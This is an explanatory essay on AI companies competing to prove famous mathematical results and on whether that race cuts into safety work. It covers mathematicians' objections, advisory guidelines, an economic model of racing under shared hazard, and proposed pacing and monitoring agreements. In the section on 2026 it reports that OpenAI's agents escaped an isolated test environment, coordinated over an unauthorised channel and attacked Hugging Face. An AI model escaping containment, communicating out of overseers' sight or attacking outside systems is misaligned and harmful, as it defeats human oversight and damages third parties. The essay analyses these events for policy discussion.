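Companies can also influence research by taking up experts' attention. Even at a week per paper, one expert would need about 14 years to check all 722 papers. Lean reduces the work of checking correctness, but somebody still has to find out what is interesting in each paper. Journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can check, Scientific American reports, and many come from people outside the frontier developers.

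June Huh, who signed the medallists' letter, said in an interview that a famous problem is valuable because solving it lets mathematicians ask the next question. He warned that if everyone writes papers and nobody reads them, people could produce more knowledge and understand less (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI's ability*).

### Why do some mathematicians disagree?

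Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is what makes mathematics valuable, but argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. They already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and no individual can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks a machine's proof could be another such tool. Nguyen first posted his argument on X, and Proofs and Prompts reprinted it in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

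Nguyen compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a major scientific challenge with large rewards. Today anyone can do it with satellite navigation, and nobody regrets the convenience. He thinks that if computers can solve problems that people thought required exceptional ingenuity, that is itself a discovery. The comparison works well when people only need the answer, but less well when the attempt teaches mathematicians something they can use elsewhere, which was the medallists' main concern.

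Others think mathematicians share the blame. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities judge people by their publications, and he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand changes to these rewards. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, disputes the medallists' claim that the profession carefully nurtures its students and ideas. He also notes that they criticised rushed announcements in a letter they had released quickly, without wide consultation.

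These are good arguments for reforming mathematics, but they don't excuse the companies. Universities that count papers create a bad incentive, but a company that releases hundreds of papers nobody understands can still make the consequences worse.

Gowers did not sign either declaration, although he had attended the conference that led to the first. In Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explains that disagreement with its content was not the main reason. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, begins with a story from when he was about 11 and tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them:

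1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

Gowers discovered that repeated differences of nth powers always end in the same constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but learned a lot from trying. He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier. His experience suggests that people can still learn from a problem after a person or machine has solved it. This is less reassuring for professional mathematicians, who usually know when a problem has been solved and get little credit for solving it again.

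Many mathematicians find AI tools useful. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and try to prove things. They have helped him return to ideas he had been putting off for years. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically himself. He is also extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political effects.

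Idrissi's experience is compatible with the complaints about credit and secrecy. He chooses the questions and reads the proofs, so mathematicians can use AI without giving up control. The medallists objected mainly to companies that use proofs to demonstrate their models.

### What rules did the advisory group propose?

After the medallists' letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the members receive no pay and have accepted no limits on what they can say publicly, apart from confidentiality requirements. AGMAI can advise companies but has no power over their decisions.

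On 29 September the group published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 people answered its request for views. The guidelines begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. The rest are for companies that continue to do so.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual process of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands the result, the company should do more of the work before release. It should also help fund people to understand the result afterwards, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money. If the company chose the recipients, it could influence research both by choosing the problems and by choosing which solutions people study.

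OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for its October release. The table compares the main requests with what it did.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Defended the tests as important for developing scientific tools |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future |
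| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| For each result, publish the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Published some summaries of reasoning and overall estimates of computing, but not the model's name, the prompts or the time for each problem |
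| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided some Lean code for roughly 300 of the 722 papers |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how the company chose them | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* report that OpenAI did not release the prompts. The company did disclose the number of attempts, an improvement on August, when it disclosed only its successes. But without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much guidance people gave the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that claims about single agents solving problems from one prompt should be considered unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

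OpenAI has a reasonable case for continuing its tests. It needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, and open problems are among the few tests that the best models can still fail. It could run them without racing mathematicians, for example by testing privately and giving people working on a problem time to publish first. This would require OpenAI to give up some claims to priority. The group's objection would remain, because researchers at the company could still use a model that nobody else could.

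Capucci, a mathematician who welcomed the guidelines, highlighted the group's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models (Capucci, 2026). This would reduce the advantage of company employees, but a well-funded department could still afford more computing than a poor one unless companies also shared the cost.

Anthropic's releases follow these rules just as unevenly. In August, two of its mathematicians studied Claude's proof about the zeros of the zeta function and wrote a short note for experts. Claude also produced a Lean proof, and two outside specialists examined the paper, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old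 math problem* reports that he wanted to avoid publishing a "massive unreadable travesty of slop". His release left mathematicians without a readable explanation of the proof.

### Should mathematicians stop working with the companies?

Members of the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body launched in September, pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. The association had 752 members and, two days after OpenAI's October release, urged all mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, goes further in a paper described in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, arguing for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics.

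The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied the same criticism to Anthropic. It argued that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that companies used such milestones as "little more than publicity" for the superintelligence they wanted to build. It also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but this point was weakened the next day, when two Lean organisations certified the proof. The point about understanding is harder to answer, although Alpöge had supplied an important idea himself.

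A boycott would probably not stop companies from producing proofs, since OpenAI says a single prompt was enough for nearly all of its October papers. It could have more effect after a proof is produced, because companies still need mathematicians to explain why a result matters and connect it to the rest of the subject, and a proof that experts ignore is less useful as publicity. But refusing to study these proofs would also delay the human understanding that the association wants to protect.

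## Does competition for milestones come at the expense of safety?

Outside mathematics, the main worry about the race is that it leaves companies too little time to make their models safe. According to this argument, a visible first earns publicity, and perhaps customers and recruits, but safety work offers few such firsts because preventing an accident attracts little publicity. Companies therefore put money, computing power and staff into capability that they would otherwise have put into safety.

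Some evidence supports the first step, though nobody has measured the rewards well. The second is plausible but has exceptions, because a reputation for safety can also attract recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this effect a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that some candidates may mention a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

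The evidence for the third step is thin. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but that could mean a tenth or a half. Staff moves are more informative. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Those already moved came mainly from teams that train and run the models.

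These moves show that the same people can do both kinds of work, so time they spend on capability is not spent on safety. But they don't show that competition for headlines had kept these people on capability, because a company that only wanted to sell good models would need the same teams. To distinguish between these two motives, outsiders would have to know how a company divided its staff and chips before and after a competitor's announcement.

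### What does the shared-hazard model predict?

Economists can use models to work out what companies should do if they compete for a prize but share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the prize as commercial leadership, so its results apply to headline milestones only to the extent that a milestone helps a company lead the market.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses another 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

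The hazard, or monthly risk of a catastrophe, rises with the capability of the models and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge time to build up, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. A catastrophe at one company eliminates the potential gains of all three companies.

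Each company tries to maximise:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (prize × chance of winning it + value the company gets anyway)

Arriving early helps a company win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a company that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

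Suppose a company is considering one more month of delay, which would reduce the total hazard over the whole period by V. There are N companies, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The delay is worthwhile if:

- under a common rule for all companies, V ≥ r
- for one company in a race, V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three companies, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, a common rule requires a reduction of only 0.25%. A racing company requires 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, or 33 times as much. The 0.75% is three times the common rule's figure because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The 7.5% arises because a month's delay would give the company's rivals a better chance of the prize.

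The table shows what follows for the speed of development and the risk.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
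| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

After 69 months, a research share of 0.06% would still give the companies more computing power for research than their entire original supply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by then they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start.

Adding a company makes the others race harder, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each company takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates. This assumes that a new company doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, companies may do less research, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five companies.

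The most surprising result is that open source would slow the companies down as much as a common rule, provided every company published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would earn no prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so the company would have to count all the hazard its research added. Gan acknowledges that real releases are far from this, because they come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can use them too. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers are even further from it, because they show competitors what its model can do but not how to build one.

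### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. When Gan lowers the 75% to 25%, a racing company needs a hazard reduction of 1.7% to accept a month's delay. That is about 7 times what a common rule requires, down from 33 times. Below about 12%, the model can't account for companies putting half their computing power into research. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but for catastrophe in general rather than for a takeoff at full speed.

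The benefit of delay also depends on using the time to learn about safety. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would require them to hurry.

A bigger problem is that Gan assumes racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly the market must reward speed to make this worthwhile. Any other reason for hurrying, such as scientific ambition or government pressure, therefore gets counted as rivalry. So we can't use the model to learn whether rivalry is why real companies move fast. Even within the model, removing the contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan does this first, but only 39% if each company already takes into account all the hazard it adds.

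The model also leaves out income from customers. When four companies race in the model, each devotes 95% of its computing power to capability and 5% to safety, leaving none to serve customers. Real companies need revenue to pay for their chips, so they would devote well under 95% to capability.

The model is more useful as a warning that remedies can look sufficient but fall short. If every company had to spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety work would lower that chance to 4%.

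### Did rivalry prevail over safety in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives these figures and several of the dates below. The table lists OpenAI's safety decisions alongside its mathematical announcements.

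| 2026 | Mathematics | Training, releases and safety |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| By 4 August | Ten results from an early GPT-6 Astra | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarts its largest training run after a pause |
| 1–5 September | Agents work on Navier–Stokes | |
| 6 September | | Jakub Pachocki calls for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes announcement | |
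| Late September | | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 6 October | 722 papers | |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills claim, with the proof withheld | |
| 22 November | | Pachocki proposes common limits on development |

The shelved release is good evidence that developers do not always put competition ahead of safety. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped the model on the eve of its developer conference because the model had done worse in safety tests. The decision probably lost the company some publicity, since the conference would have been an excellent place for a launch. Commercial caution could also explain the decision, because an attack by a model that customers were already using might have been much more expensive than a missed launch.

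The restart on 28 August is harder to interpret. OpenAI says the model that solved Navier–Stokes had been in training since that day, so it probably came from the restarted run. Within days, OpenAI was using the model in a group that grew to about 10,000 agents, although a much smaller group of agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

These dates alone don't prove neglect. OpenAI may have restarted the run because its new safeguards were ready. The Navier–Stokes agents used a stored copy of the internet, which should also have made it harder for them to attack anything outside. An investigator would need to know which checks OpenAI required before it started the agents, and whether the rumour about Anthropic led anybody to shorten those checks.

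Anthropic also accepted a delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had listed its shares 11 days earlier, so it had shareholders who could object to such delays.

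Both companies could still make headlines, however. OpenAI published its 722 papers soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, using a model that outsiders couldn't try. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof ten days before it announced the delay, and it could keep testing its existing models on open problems until January. A company can therefore be careful about what it sells while competing for milestones with what it runs internally. Holding back a product protects customers, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were in a test environment.

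### Can milestones make the public safer?

A famous proof can also help safety by showing people how fast AI is improving. Pachocki used mathematics this way in his November essay. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgraded model suddenly began to solve long-standing ones. He warned that a similar rush of discoveries could happen in AI research itself "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

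The essay also disclosed a less glamorous measure of progress, log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The upgraded model that did well at mathematics scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

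OpenAI said that publishing these figures would help its competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi thanked the company for sharing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. The figures track progress better than a proof does because they cover every model in the series, while a company can announce a proof without disclosing its failures. But newspapers around the world covered Navier–Stokes, and few people outside the field would have noticed a fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

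Getting governments' attention doesn't guarantee that they will slow AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites the Navier–Stokes proof as a possible example of AI advancing too quickly and as the best evidence that two American companies lead the field. A government could see the proof as a reason for caution or as a reason to make sure its own companies win. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

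Milestones would be a better warning if companies told governments about them before announcing them publicly. Officials would learn just as much about the speed of progress, and the company would have less reason to rush out an announcement. The company would also get less publicity, so its willingness to accept this would be some evidence of its motives.

### Would the proposed remedies change the reward for being first?

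In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He expected that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

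CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

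OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, but thezvi thinks neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies do not change the reward for being first. Their main value is that they make other agreements possible. If companies agree to go slowly, each can gain by secretly speeding up, and an evaluator on site is more likely to notice than one outside.

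The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, has a similar limitation. It asks for internal controls, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan points out that it also does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

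An agreement on speed would change companies' incentives, because a company that kept to it could not get ahead by rushing and would not fall behind by waiting. Before Amodei's essay, a letter from early September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had already called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Such an agreement would have to include nearly every developer. In Gan's model, if one company of three slows to the level of the common rule on its own, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

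Pachocki's proposal is the most specific from a developer. Companies would agree not to pass a certain level of capability, measured partly by log-perplexity, until they had reached a milestone in monitoring their models. Since every company would need this safety result to continue, they might even compete to reach it first, although a company that found a better monitoring method would have to share it with its rivals for the whole industry to move on.

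However, this measurement could be misleading. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. For example, if a model treats "unhappy" as one token and gives it a one-in-four chance, its score is ln 4, or 1.39. If another model splits the word into "un" and "happy" and gives each a one-in-two chance, its average score per token is ln 2, or 0.69. Both models predicted the word equally well, but the second would seem much closer to the limit.

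Log-perplexity also misses improvements from later training. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the progress came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If companies limited only perplexity, they could keep racing to improve later training and competing for famous proofs with models just below the limit. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well, but as of late November the companies had not agreed on a limit.

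American competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways developers could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is normally suspect under competition law. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution might stop companies from cooperating. Felstead therefore wants legislation or official guidance that protects genuine safety work. Sharing accident reports would probably be easier to defend than a pause, but would do much less to change the incentive to race.

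By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. His second essay proposes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

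Of Amodei's five principles, the wait would most reduce the advantage of being ahead, because competitors would have two or three months to catch up. But if the wait applied only to AI research, the company could still announce a famous proof on the first day, so the wait would affect the race for commercial leadership more than the race for headlines.

Critics disagree about whether this goes too far or not far enough. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the leading company. A slowdown could help that company keep its lead. Gan's model can't test this objection because all its companies start from the same position.

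It is also unclear what companies would slow down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would have almost no effect on the competition for milestones, since OpenAI has won its biggest headlines with unreleased models.

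International coordination has made the least progress. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. It will be difficult to negotiate a joint slowdown with China while trying to hold back its AI development.

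Public rankings of safety practice instead give companies a visible first place to compete for in safety. Even a modest reward could help. In the earlier example, two developers each had 10 units of effort and put 5 into a headline worth 40. If all their other research was safety work, and they could compete in the same way for a prize of 20 for it, each would put only about 3.6 units into the headline.

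A safety ranking works only if it measures safety and not paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Companies would also have the same reason to influence a safety ranking as they do any other benchmark. Embedded evaluators could help by checking what companies do, but they would need permission to publish enough detail for others to compare companies.
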